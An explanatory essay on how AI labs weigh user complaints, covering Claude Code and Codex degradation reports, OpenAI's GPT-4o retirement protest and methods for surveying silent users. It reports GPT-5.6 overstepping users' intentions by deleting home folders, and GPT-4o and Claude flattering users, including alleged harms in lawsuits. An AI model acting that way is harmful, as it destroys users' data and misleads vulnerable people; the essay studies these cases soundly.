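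The instruction about length limited Claude to 25 words between actions and, usually, 100 in its final answer. Anthropic tested it for several weeks and saw no decline. The company ran a broader set of evaluations only after the complaints, and one of them showed a 3 percent drop. The earlier tests were accurate but too narrow to detect it.

Anthropic's decision to lower the default effort also began with complaints. Some users had objected that Claude thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable, so the company switched and told users why. When people complained about the results, it made the setting more visible so that they could change it back, but most left it on medium. That could mean they were content, but it could equally mean they had missed the notice or never got round to changing the setting.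 Anthropic acted on the complaints and restored the higher default.

Public anger peaked when the problem was hard to diagnose. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) appeared in Fortune on April 14, after Anthropic had fixed the first two problems and before it introduced the third. Users who hadn't installed the latest version could still have had the deletion bug. An engineer who tested the current version that day might have found nothing wrong and dismissed weeks of accurate reports. When a complaint arrives, the lab needs to test the version the user had when the trouble occurred.

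Anthropic credited users who had sent feedback through the tool or posted "specific, reproducible examples" with helping it find the faults. Willison (2026) concluded that the large volume of complaints was "grounded in real problems". Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the same version as the public, that it would test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on a broad set of evaluations, and that it would gradually release any change that might make the model less capable.

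### Was GPT-5.6 Sol thinking less?

OpenAI faced a similar complaint in July 2026, soon after it released GPT-5.6 Sol. On July 12, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI announced changes that would make Sol "more efficient across the board" and let subscribers do more before reaching their limits. His announcement, which Willison reproduces, did not mention how long the model would reason.

A user on X then said that Sol's "juice values", the internal numbers that control how much a model thinks before it answers, were far lower than on release day. The user also said that the values for Terra and Luna, two cheaper models in the same family, had not changed. This report was more persuasive than a general impression that Sol had become lazy, because it identified a specific setting and two models without the problem.

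OpenAI responded with a denial, then a partial admission. thezvi's *Better Call Sol The Workhorse* quotes Tibo's statement, which began "No nerfing, only good stuff!" ("nerfing" means weakening a product). Later in the statement, Tibo wrote that to find out why Sol was using up subscribers' allowances so quickly, "we ran some experiments where reasoning efforts were changed". OpenAI had since reversed those changes. He attributed other savings to more efficient computing and to a smaller limit on how much text the model could handle at once.

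OpenAI had altered the reasoning settings, as the user suspected. In its statement, OpenAI did not give the size or dates of the change or the number of people affected, so it is unclear how much worse the answers became. The comparison with release day is also unreliable because, according to thezvi, for its first few days Sol reasoned one level above the setting users had chosen. Some of the apparent decline could have been a return to the intended level.

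A more serious fault in the same model came to light through very few reports. Willison quotes Sottiaux's account of "a handful" of cases in which GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted files. This mostly happened when users had given it full access to their computers without the usual protections. The model would try to redefine the location of the user's home folder so that it could store temporary files, but would mistakenly delete the real folder. One person reported losing almost everything on his Mac.

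thezvi notes that OpenAI had already reported in GPT-5.6's system card that the model exceeded users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI worked out from users' reports when this tendency destroyed files. A handful of reports was enough because each described damage that a computer's owner could hardly mistake for something else.

### The decline in Codex that OpenAI could not confirm

Users' complaints have not always led to a clear fault. In autumn 2025, a growing number of people complained that Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had become worse around the launch of a new model on September 15. OpenAI investigated, although neither its main product statistics nor its employees' own use showed any immediate sign of a problem. Tibo (2025) reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* on October 31 that the team had "not found a conclusive large issue" that would explain a steady decline.

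To find the cause, OpenAI moved all its staff onto the version that customers used and removed more than 60 optional settings. It also improved the feedback command so that engineers could trace a bad conversation to the hardware that had produced it. Staff sorted through more than 100 reports a day, and a separate group spent a week proposing causes and testing them one by one.

They found several small problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so they removed it. Codex also did worse in long sessions where it repeatedly replaced the conversation with a summary, and such sessions were becoming more common. A bug made the model switch languages in the middle of a sentence in fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions. Users had complained that tasks took longer. Response times had improved overall, but in a few of the reported sessions the model was retrying failed steps and waiting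 longer each time.

Part of the decline may have come from changes in how people used the tool, such as connecting it to more outside software. These users do get worse results, but restoring the old model would not help them.

People can also think a tool has become worse when nothing has changed. Suppose a tool succeeds at 60 percent of a user's tasks every week. It will succeed at the first three tasks for about 22 percent of users (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), and many of them will expect that to continue. When it then fails at four tasks in ten, they will think it has declined. It will fail at the first three tasks for another 6 percent, who could later conclude that it had improved, but many of them will have stopped using it by then.

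OpenAI's investigation nevertheless missed a fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the developer johnzfitch describes finding in January 2026 that every version of Codex since October 1 had been removing certain settings before it ran other programs. Without these settings, some programs could not find the fast mathematical software or graphics chips on the user's computer, and they switched to slower methods without warning. In johnzfitch's test, one calculation took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.24. He or she sent OpenAI the cause, a way to reproduce it and the measurements on January 8, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day.

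The discovery shows that some users who complained that Codex was slow were right, but only those with particular setups. It can't explain complaints from September, since the faulty version did not exist yet. OpenAI had compared versions from before and after October 1 and found that they performed equally well, presumably because its test machines did not have the setup that triggered the fault. Users with unusual setups may therefore have a large problem even when a lab reports finding none.

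### Too many names, then too few

Accurate complaints can also lead a lab to overcorrect. In September 2026 some users objected that ChatGPT addressed them by name at the start of nearly every answer. OpenAI told the model to use names less often. After GPT-6.2 came out in November, other users complained that ChatGPT never used their names at all. One had checked six conversations, and another got generic pet names instead of a nickname that ChatGPT remembered. *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Justin Bleuel thanked the user who had checked six conversations, announced a fix in December and said "we, admittedly, overcorrected!"

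Users who objected to ChatGPT using their names and users who objected when it didn't both described its behaviour correctly. But their complaints couldn't show OpenAI how often most people want to hear their names, because who complains depends on the current setting. Suppose that 10 percent of users dislike being called by name, 10 percent enjoy it and the rest don't care. When the model uses names constantly, nearly all the complaints will come from the first group, and when it stops, nearly all will come from the second. A lab that always responds to the latest complaints will keep switching between the two settings even though users' opinions haven't changed. It could do better by letting people choose, or by finding out what the 80 percent who don't care would accept.

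### What the accurate reports had in common

These cases can't show how often a wave of complaints is right. Labs have more reason to publish an investigation that found a cause than one that found nothing, so the published record probably makes users look more reliable than they are. But the cases do suggest which reports deserve the most attention.

The most useful reports described something another person could check, such as an absurd answer, a sentence that switched languages or a program that ran eleven times slower. The discussion *Codex is rapidly degrading* on OpenAI's forum is much less informative. Its contributors mention a program that hangs, a suspected outage, disappointing work and restrictive ethical rules, and several just agree with the previous poster. An engineer would not know which problem to test first. Such a mixture of complaints could still come from several real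 faults at once, as it did with Claude in 2025.

A fault is easier to believe when somebody else can reproduce it, but one bad answer isn't enough, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. Suppose an engineer runs a user's request 20 times on both the old and new versions of a model, and the old one fails once while the new one fails nine times. If the versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear in less than 1 percent of such tests. If the old version failed four times and the new one six, there would be almost no evidence that the new one was worse.

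Complaints are also stronger evidence of a fault when they come from people who use the model for different purposes and have different reasons to complain. In April 2025, people who were joking about trolleys, discussing art and testing the model's safety all received the same kind of flattery, and they had no shared habit or grievance that would explain it. If every report comes from people who want the same older model back, their shared preference could explain the complaints just as well as a fault could.

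Finally, complaints about a real fault should begin when something changed. Timing alone is weak evidence, because a model launch also brings publicity and new users. The Codex complaints, for example, began around a launch but were not traced to one large fault. Comparing users who got the change with users who did not gives stronger evidence. If users of version 43 report a problem and users of version 42 doing the same work do not, publicity is a poor explanation, since both groups have read the same news.

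## What did the campaign to keep GPT-4o show about its users?

The people who campaigned to keep GPT-4o wanted a particular model back and knew that OpenAI had removed it on purpose, whereas complaints about Claude Code and Codex were mostly reports that something had stopped working. Engineers could not settle the GPT-4o dispute by reproducing a bug, so OpenAI had to work out who the protesters were, what they had lost and how many others felt the same.

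### OpenAI removes the model twice

GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). GPT-5 replaced it on August 7, 2025. The release notes listed eight older models for retirement (quoted in Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). An account lost the old models as soon as it received GPT-5, and existing conversations opened in GPT-5.

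Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reversed the decision the next day, writing on Reddit that the company would bring GPT-4o back for subscribers and "will watch usage to determine how long to support it". By August 12 all paying users had it in their menus, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. According to Platformer, he also conceded that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on for their work "was a mistake".

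One of OpenAI's aims for GPT-5 was to spare users a confusing menu of models, but the protesters wanted that menu back. Subscribers regained the option to use GPT-4o, but in September OpenAI began switching sensitive or emotional conversations to other models even when the user had selected it.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to other models, and because they preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". According to OpenAI, this feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had better personalities, gave more help with creative ideas and let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm. The company wanted to concentrate on the models most people used, now that it had made these improvements and only 0.1 percent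 of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

The announcement gave no safety reason for the retirement. But people briefed on the decision said in a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima that officials gave one in internal meetings, saying the company found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm. If so, the decision might not have changed even if the campaigners had disproved the usage figure.

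Users protested again anyway. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a podcast host telling Altman during a live recording that thousands of messages about the model were arriving in the chat. This time OpenAI kept to its date, though business customers could use GPT-4o inside custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. On March 11, OpenAI also removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT, one of the two models it had improved in response to the first protest, so anyone who had switched to it from GPT-4o in February had to switch again within four weeks.

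### What the protesters wrote

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between August 6 and 14, 2025. Two researchers read and labelled all the posts.

About 27 percent of the posts expressed attachment to the model, for instance by calling it a friend or mourning it. About 13 percent expressed reliance on the model as a tool, which Lai calls instrumental dependency, and 6 percent expressed both. One user described the sudden loss as a huge blow to a creative business. Another had named the model Rui and felt that Rui existed only in GPT-4o.

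The 13 percent figure probably overstates how many posts were about work. Only 55 posts, or 3.7 percent, received the label for productivity and automating tasks. A more common label in the same group covers posts from people who felt respected, understood or more confident when they used the model.

Lai also investigated why personal losses turned into demands for rights. Lai used software to search the posts for mentions of a lost choice, such as "no option", and for rights language, such as "user control". Rights language appeared in 27.7 percent of the posts that mentioned a lost choice and 14.9 percent of the rest. In the 31 posts with coercive wording, such as "forced", the share was 51.6 percent. Posts that described a lost choice in milder terms used rights language no more often than posts that didn't mention one, so the 31 coercive posts account for the whole difference.

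The 51.6 percent is 16 of 31 posts. One account in the sample wrote 79 posts, so a few people could have written most of the 16. Lai treats the result as a suggestive association, not proof of a cause. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) cites the study as proof that users who lose their choice are twice as likely to join the resistance. The study can't show that, because everyone in the sample had already joined.

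The software also missed about nine in ten of the posts in which Lai's human readers saw a lost choice, so hundreds of such posts ended up in the comparison group. Lai's accuracy figures imply that the readers saw a lost choice or a sudden, imposed change in roughly 670 posts, or 45 percent of the total. By that estimate, protesters complained about how OpenAI had made the change more often than they expressed attachment to the model.

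These percentages describe the protest and can't be applied to ChatGPT's users as a whole. People who liked GPT-5, or who hadn't noticed the change, had no reason to post under a slogan demanding the old model. The percentages don't describe the protesters very well either, because they count posts instead of people. The ten most active accounts wrote 416 posts, so in principle they could have written all 402 of the posts that expressed attachment.

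Lai's restriction to English matters too. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, searched for the model's name and collected 150 posts, mostly from X, from the first 48 hours. Of the 74 Japanese posts, 78 percent expressed attachment, compared with 38 percent of the 76 English ones. Naito attributes the gap to cultural differences in how people see themselves in relation to others. But both groups of posters selected themselves, so they may have differed in other ways, such as what they used ChatGPT for. Whatever the cause, a lab that read only the English posts would have misjudged the reaction in Japan.

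Wu followed the hashtag for much longer, from August 2025 to March 2026, and collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages. A language model sorted them by topic, reason and demand. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent cited trust or a continuing relationship, 29 percent cited users' rights, and 28 percent said no other model was an adequate replacement. Of the posts that made a demand, 46 percent called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42 percent called for access to GPT-4o. These figures are provisional because so far only one person has checked the reasons, in a sample of 200 posts, and agreed moderately well with the language model. Nobody has checked the demands in this way.

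The posts came from 6,270 accounts, an average of almost ten per account. The #Keep4o Community (2026) estimates that the movement produced more than a million posts. The two counts could both be right, because Wu left out replies and reposts and couldn't retrieve deleted posts.

### How many people is 0.1 percent?

OpenAI's usage figure covers people who never posted, which makes it potentially much better evidence about users in general. But the company did not publish the number of people behind the percentage or state which total it had used. The answer varies a great deal:

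| Total assumed | People choosing GPT-4o each day |
|---|---|
| 100 million daily users (Quiroz-Gutierrez's estimate) | 100,000 |
| 700 million weekly users (ChatGPT's total in August 2025) | 700,000 |
| 800 million users (the campaigners' figure) | 800,000 |

Even the lowest estimate is about 16 times the number of accounts in Wu's collection, so most people who still chose the model every day apparently never wrote an original post with the hashtag.

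The campaigners call the 0.1 percent figure a "fallacy" because the total includes free users, who could not choose GPT-4o at all. They have a point, because if one user in 20 paid (an invented figure), 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who had the option. The 0.1 percent figure also doesn't measure how many free users would have chosen the model if they could.

Other features of the product held the number down. According to To Vima, subscribers had to pick GPT-4o from a submenu for each new chat, so people who only mildly preferred it might not have bothered. Some who did pick it found their conversations switched to another model, and may have given up. Others had cancelled their subscriptions and were no longer counted. A daily figure also misses people who use a model only once or twice a week. If nobody had chosen GPT-4o on more than one day of the week, 0.1 percent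 a day would have added up to 0.7 percent.

The number could also have been too high as a measure of preference. Altman had announced that how long the model stayed available would depend on usage, which gave supporters a reason to select it as often as they could.

Even after these corrections, only a minority of subscribers chose GPT-4o. In the most generous case, different people chose the model each day and only one user in 20 paid, so the weekly 0.7 percent would be 14 percent of subscribers. Some of the other 86 percent might still have preferred GPT-4o if OpenAI had made it the default. Its heavy use before August 2025 was likewise weak evidence that people preferred it, since Willison notes that many users had simply stayed with the default.

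Altman promised to watch usage but did not set a threshold. Had OpenAI announced in August that it would keep GPT-4o as long as, say, 1 percent of subscribers used it each week, outsiders would at least have known what the 0.1 percent meant for the decision. Without a threshold, the company could have called almost any small number too small.

### The campaigners' own survey

Supporters of the model also collected data. For *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey*, Duchesne and Xu (2025) questioned 645 people in December 2025, mainly about disability and health. Of the GPT-4o users with a disability or condition, 65 percent described the model as a significant or essential aid. Many autistic respondents valued its predictable style, which they said helped them process information and prepare for social situations.

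Duchesne and Xu recruited respondents through the #keep4o hashtag and a Reddit forum for complaints about ChatGPT. They disclose that they both belong to the campaign and warn readers not to generalise to average ChatGPT users. The warning applies especially to their finding that, among current users with a condition who had looked for a replacement, 95 percent had not found an adequate one. People who had found one by December had much less reason to be reading #keep4o, so recruiting this way would have produced a high percentage even if most users had switched happily.

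In February 2026, Duchesne and Xu followed up with an even narrower group, people who had a condition and had already said that they used GPT-4o as an aid. Half of them, 110 people, replied. All 80 who had tried GPT-5.2 as a replacement said it did not meet their needs. The follow-up went out four days after OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, when respondents knew that praising GPT-5.2 might weaken their case for keeping GPT-4o.

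Duchesne and Xu's boldest claim is that GPT-4o's benefits are comparable to those of antidepressants. In their survey, how heavily people relied on the model explained 8.4 percent of the variation in how much they said their lives had improved. Antidepressant trials randomly assign patients to a drug or a placebo, so the drug is the only systematic difference between the groups. The survey's respondents rated their own past wellbeing from memory, and people whose lives had improved for other reasons may have credited GPT-4o.

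Campaigners have also overstated the survey's results. They wrote in their case file that therapists who had discussed GPT-4o with patients were "exclusively positive", but the survey included no therapists. Of 75 respondents, 47 percent reported that their therapist or specialist viewed their use of the model positively, and none reported that their therapist or specialist was concerned.

The survey is still useful as a collection of individual reports. More than 200 people with disabilities or health conditions described a tool they found hard to replace, and a lab could follow up on such reports without knowing how common these experiences are.

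### The case for keeping the model

The campaigners' best argument is that Altman broke his promises. He had pledged plenty of notice. According to the press release, he repeated in a livestream on October 29 that OpenAI had "no plans to sunset 4o". Three months later, subscribers got 15 days' notice. Some had built the model into their work, and the campaigners say that thousands had renewed their subscriptions because of his assurances.

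Campaigners also object to being called unwell. They argue that OpenAI encouraged people to bond with the model, then treated the bond as a disorder once it became inconvenient. When the company launched GPT-4o, Altman posted the word "her", the title of a film about a man who falls in love with an AI. Campaigners reject the words "addiction" and "delusion", and compare the model to an aid that helps them deal with other people. Of the posts in Wu's collection that made a demand, 13 percent opposed such labels.

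OpenAI gave GPT-4o's users some cause for resentment. At the GPT-5 launch, it had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Wu also confirms that an employee known as Roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped that it would die soon, in a post that was later deleted.

The campaigners are largely right on this point. Attachment to a chatbot is not an illness in itself, and neither Lai nor Wu assessed anybody's mental health. A psychiatrist who spoke to Quiroz-Gutierrez found the attachment unsurprising, and a psychologist thought some users could grieve as they would for a friend. A diagnosis wouldn't invalidate the complaint about notice either, because a lonely or depressed subscriber can still be right that a company broke its promise.

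The press release goes much further, alleging that OpenAI planned the removal while deceiving subscribers to protect its holiday revenue. The sequence of announcements shows that the company changed its position, but not that it had already decided to retire the model when Altman spoke in October.

In May 2026 the campaign proposed a compromise: people who wanted GPT-4o would pay an extra fee and accept a daily limit. The number who signed up would have been much better evidence of how strongly people wanted the model than any number of posts. But the campaigners also wanted OpenAI to freeze the model, which would have prevented the company from correcting any dangerous behaviour.

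### The people who wanted GPT-4o gone

Other people were pressing OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4o. The company had already rolled back one version of the model in April 2025 because it flattered users. Fortune (2025) reported that six adults and one teenager, or their representatives, filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California that November. The plaintiffs alleged that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide and delusions, and that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic".

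By the end of January 2026 there were thirteen such cases, which a judge allowed to proceed together. The Tech Justice Law Project, which had brought more than half of them, condemned OpenAI in its *TJLP Statement on OpenAI Retiring Dangerous ChatGPT 4o Model* (2026) for bringing the model back in August and for profiting by restricting it to subscribers. The group suspected that OpenAI was retiring GPT-4o to limit its legal liability.

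According to The Decoder, a victims' support group has collected about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most of them involving GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was the default model in the most popular chatbot for well over a year, so it would probably account for most cases even if it were no more dangerous than other models.

The lawsuits and the protest are both poor evidence of how often GPT-4o helped or hurt people, because the protest drew people who believed it had helped them and the lawsuits came from people who believed it had hurt them or their relatives. When OpenAI restored the model after a day of protest, it was responding to a group that excluded the people the model might have harmed most, since anyone who had died could not take part.

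### Which of the four claims the protest supported

The protest provided little evidence of a fault in the newer models. Many users complained that these had lost GPT-4o's empathy, and Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this claim in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*. They ran 14 scripted emotional conversations five times each on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and an AI judge scored the 2,100 replies. Average empathy scores were almost identical, at 8.73 out of 10 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but slightly worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70).

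The test doesn't prove that users imagined the change. GPT-5-mini is a smaller model than the ones that replaced GPT-4o for subscribers, and Keeman and Keeman instructed every model to be warm, which could have hidden differences in their default warmth. The judge may also have missed what users meant by empathy, such as humour or the rhythm of a reply. OpenAI acknowledged that people preferred GPT-4o's warmth and added controls for it, so users may have lost something they valued even if the newer models weren't defective.

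The protest showed that some users sincerely preferred GPT-4o, and the usage figure suggests that at least 100,000 people still chose it each day. The protest was not evidence that most users wanted the model back. OpenAI's decision in August to offer it as an option fit this evidence better than making it the default again would have.

There is moderate evidence that the removal hurt some people. Users described specific losses of work and support, and there was distress outside the campaign too. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, found members grieving over the change to GPT-5. But nobody measured users' wellbeing before and after the removal, so it is not known how many people were harmed or how badly. Losing the model could have hurt some people even if using it hurt others, as the lawsuits claim.

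The claim of unfair treatment had the strongest support. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice or any way for users to keep it, and Altman admitted the mistake. The case is less clear for February 2026, when the company announced the date, gave reasons and offered newer models with adjustable warmth. But it gave only 15 days' notice after promising plenty, well below the "minimum of several months" that Platformer had recommended after the first protest. OpenAI could have established this from its own announcements, regardless of how many people complained.

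## How can a lab learn the views of users who do not complain?

OpenAI's usage figure for GPT-4o could not show how many people would have preferred the model if it had been easier to choose. To find that out, the company would have had to ask them. A lab can reach silent users in several ways, and each of them misses somebody:

| Method | What it measures | Whom it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
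| Survey of randomly chosen users | How many users hold an opinion | People who don't reply | Interrupting thousands of users |
| Weighted panel | How many users, or members of the public, hold an opinion | People who never join panels | A polling firm's fee |
| Deliberative panel | What people think once they have heard the arguments | People who can't or won't give up a weekend | Experts, briefing materials and members' time |
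| Interviews | People's reasons, in their own words | People who don't want to talk | Analysing the transcripts |
| Usage data | What people do | People who have left | Users' privacy |

### Asking a random sample

A lab has a list of its accounts, so it can pick 10,000 at random and ask their owners whether they prefer a model's old style or its new one. If 1,000 reply, and people's opinions don't affect whether they reply, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, whether the lab has a million users or a billion.

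Most people ignore surveys, and their opinions may well affect who replies. Suppose a lab surveys 10,000 users, 1,000 reply, and 30 percent of those want the old style. The share among all 10,000 could be anywhere from 3 percent, if none of the other 9,000 agree, to 93 percent, if all of them do.

The lab can narrow this range by choosing 500 of the 9,000 at random and following up with reminders and a small payment. If 300 of the 500 reply, and 15 percent of those want the old style, the best estimate for all 10,000 people is 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 15, or 16.5 percent. Before allowing for sampling error, the share could be as low as 11 percent if none of the remaining 200 want the old style, or as high as 47 percent if all of them do.

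The lab should draw its sample from the accounts that existed the day before the change, so that the sample includes people who have since left.

### Weighting a panel

Instead of drawing a new sample each time, a lab can question a panel of people who have agreed in advance to take surveys. Heavy users are more likely to join, so the lab has to correct the mix. Take a panel with these members:

| | Share of panel | Share of all users | Want the old style |
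|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 60% | 10% | 70% |
| Light users | 40% | 90% | 20% |

The raw result counts every answer equally, while the weighted result counts each group according to its share of all users:

raw result = 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 20 = 50 percent

weighted result = 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 20 = 25 percent

Each heavy user's answer counts as 10/60, or about 0.17 of a person, and each light user's as 90/40, or 2.25 people. This weighting makes the estimate less precise because most of the weight falls on light users, a minority of the panel. With 1,000 members, the margin of error is about 3.5 points, compared with 2.7 for a random sample of the same size.

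Weighting works only if the panel's light users think like other light users, and its heavy users like other heavy users. If only 10 percent of light users outside the panel want the old style, the true share among all users is close to 16 percent, and the panel's answers would not reveal the mistake. The Census Bureau's weighted vaccination survey probably went wrong in this way. Weighting also can't represent a group that is missing from the panel, since there are no answers to multiply.

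The lab should sort people by how much they used the model before the change. Someone who used the model all day may hate the new version and start opening it once a week. If the lab sorts by current usage, it will count this person as a light user and multiply their answer by 2.25 instead of 0.17.

Anthropic (2026) weighted a much larger panel for a survey of what Americans think about AI. The polling firm YouGov questioned 51,993 people in late 2025, and Anthropic adjusted the results for state, age, gender, education and race. About 6 percent of respondents used AI every day both at work and in private life. They worried less about every harm the survey listed and trusted AI companies more than other Americans did, but 74 percent of them wanted the government involved in AI, compared with 71 percent overall. A panel full of heavy users would therefore have overstated trust in AI companies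 but given a nearly correct figure for support for government involvement, and a lab can't know in advance which results such a panel will distort.

Anthropic did not weight the answers by how much people use AI, and people who take online surveys may use it more than others. The published margin of error of 0.6 points accounts only for chance variation in who was sampled, not for this possible bias.

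### Giving people time and information

Survey respondents often have to give an immediate opinion on a trade-off they have never considered. Members of a deliberative panel read briefing materials, discuss the issue and have a chance to question experts before giving their opinions. Meta has used this method for its chatbots, working with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab.

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a forum that Meta held in October 2023. YouGov interviewed 16,344 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and about a third said they were interested in taking part. Of those interviewed, 1,545 people (9.4 percent) took part. They spent a weekend in small online groups, where software managed the queue of speakers and prompted quiet members to talk. In surveys before and after the discussions, they rated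 38 proposals on matters such as how human a chatbot should seem and whether it should remember past conversations. A control group of 1,108 people completed both surveys without joining the discussions.

The control group makes it possible to separate the effect of the discussions from whatever else changed people's minds that month:

effect = participants' change in rating − control group's change in rating

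In the United States, this effect was statistically significant for only four of the 38 proposals, and chance alone would produce about two. It was significant for seven in Brazil, eight in Germany and eleven in Spain. The largest American shift was against letting a chatbot use past conversations without telling the user. The weekend made no detectable difference on most proposals, so an ordinary survey might have given much the same answers for less money.

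Chang and colleagues describe the participants as highly representative, partly because their initial opinions resembled the control group's. But the control group also consisted of people who had said they were interested, so the comparison can't show how participants differed from the two-thirds who had not. Before the discussions began, the German participants differed significantly even from their control group on 13 proposals. For example, they were more opposed to letting people have romantic relationships with chatbots.

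Meta reports in *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* that the forum shaped its approach to chatbot memory and to notifying users, and helped persuade designers to give AI agents a more neutral default manner. Outsiders can't tell whether Meta would have made the same choices anyway. Meta also credits an earlier forum, about bullying in virtual worlds, with a direct role in a more specific change, the addition of a tool that detects speech and helps with muting.

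Later forums have covered more countries and companies. After the October 2024 forum, Stanford announced that Meta would disclose more about how it used the results (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*). But Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026, lists what the 887 participants wanted and does not name any product that changed. In November 2025, Meta and five other companies, including Microsoft and Cohere, consulted 503 people in the United States and India about AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants were wary of using agents for risky medical or financial tasks. They were less wary if the user had to give final approval, a condition that a yes-or-no survey would have missed.

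### Asking people to compare answers

Surveys often ask for opinions about behaviour that people have never experienced. About four in ten participants in Meta's 2023 forum had not used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot beforehand. OpenAI avoided part of this problem by showing people answers instead of describing them.

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 prompts and explained their choices. The prompts covered subjects where people disagree about what a model should do. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers by how well they followed the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

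The 80 percent agreement is weaker support for the Model Spec than it looks. If OpenAI compared the rankings pair by pair, random rankings would have agreed half the time. GPT-5 Thinking had also learned from data about human preferences, so it may have agreed with people because of that training and not because the Spec's text matches their views.

To turn the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec, OpenAI had a researcher read the responses and a model search them for patterns. It adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. In its internal review, it considered risks that participants had not been asked to weigh, such as whether a permissive rule could make mass political manipulation possible. It did not check with the participants that the final proposals reflected what they had meant. The direct result was new wording in the Spec, which does not by itself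 change how a model answers.

In 2023, Anthropic ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation. They asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic then trained a model on the results.

OpenAI published its study on August 27, 2025, while it was still dealing with the protest over GPT-4o. But participants had ranked single answers to prompts OpenAI had chosen, so the study couldn't measure how many people missed the old model. Reading one answer also doesn't reveal whether a model's habits become tiresome or harmful over several weeks. A lab could test for this by giving a random sample of users the old and new versions for two weeks each, in random order and without labels, then asking which they would keep.

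### Interviewing people about their reasons

A survey can show that 25 percent of users want the old style without revealing what they like about it. Interviews can reveal that, but until recently they were too expensive to run in large numbers. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes how the company used Claude as the interviewer. During one week in December 2025, it invited everyone with a Claude.ai account, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Claude asked each of them a set list of questions, followed up on their answers and later sorted the transcripts by theme.

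Many people first said they wanted AI to make them more productive, but when Claude followed up by asking what that would allow them to do, they talked about cooking with their mother or spending time with their children. Similarly, a user who demands an old model back might turn out to want shorter answers, which the lab could provide without restoring the model.

The percentages from these interviews are much less useful. The participants all volunteered, and Anthropic acknowledges that its users are probably early adopters keen on new technology. How a question is asked also affects the answers. Only 22 percent of interviewees raised jobs or the economy as a concern, while 64 percent of respondents to Anthropic's survey of Americans were worried about job loss. Claude users may be less worried, but the survey also showed people a list of 20 possible harms, while the interviewees had to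 think of job loss themselves.

Anthropic says the interviews inform how it builds Claude. Most of the plans it describes are for more research, including a study of whether Claude improves people's lives over time.

### Studying what people do

Usage data include people who would never answer a survey, and can reveal problems that users are unlikely to report, such as flattery they enjoy. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) randomly sampled a million Claude conversations and used software to find about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of these. The rate rose to 25 percent when people asked about relationships, often because Claude had accepted one side of a quarrel as the whole story.

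Claude was also twice as likely to be sycophantic when the user had argued with it (18 percent versus 9 percent), and users argued most often about relationships. Anthropic wrote artificial conversations that imitated this pressure and used them to train its next models. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as the previous version. This project had the clearest effect on a released model of the lab projects described here. But Anthropic notes that other parts of the training also changed, so it can't attribute the whole improvement to these conversations.

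Even this study depended partly on people who had chosen to give feedback. To compare the models, Anthropic gave each one the beginnings of real conversations in which an earlier Claude had been sycophantic. For privacy reasons, it used conversations that users had shared with the company by pressing thumbs up or thumbs down.

The million conversations also overrepresented heavy users. Someone who has 100 conversations a month is far more likely to appear in the sample than someone who has one. Anthropic reduced the problem by counting each user once, which left about 639,000 conversations, but heavy users were still more likely to be included. A lab that wants to know about typical users should pick the accounts first and then one conversation from each.

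### When people say one thing and do another

Surveys and usage data can contradict each other. In a trial of its interviewer with 1,250 professionals, Anthropic (2025) found that 65 percent described AI mainly as helping them with their tasks and 35 percent as doing the tasks for them. In actual Claude conversations, the shares were 47 and 49 percent. The interviews and the conversations may have involved different people. The professionals may also have edited Claude's work after the conversation ended, or overestimated their own involvement.

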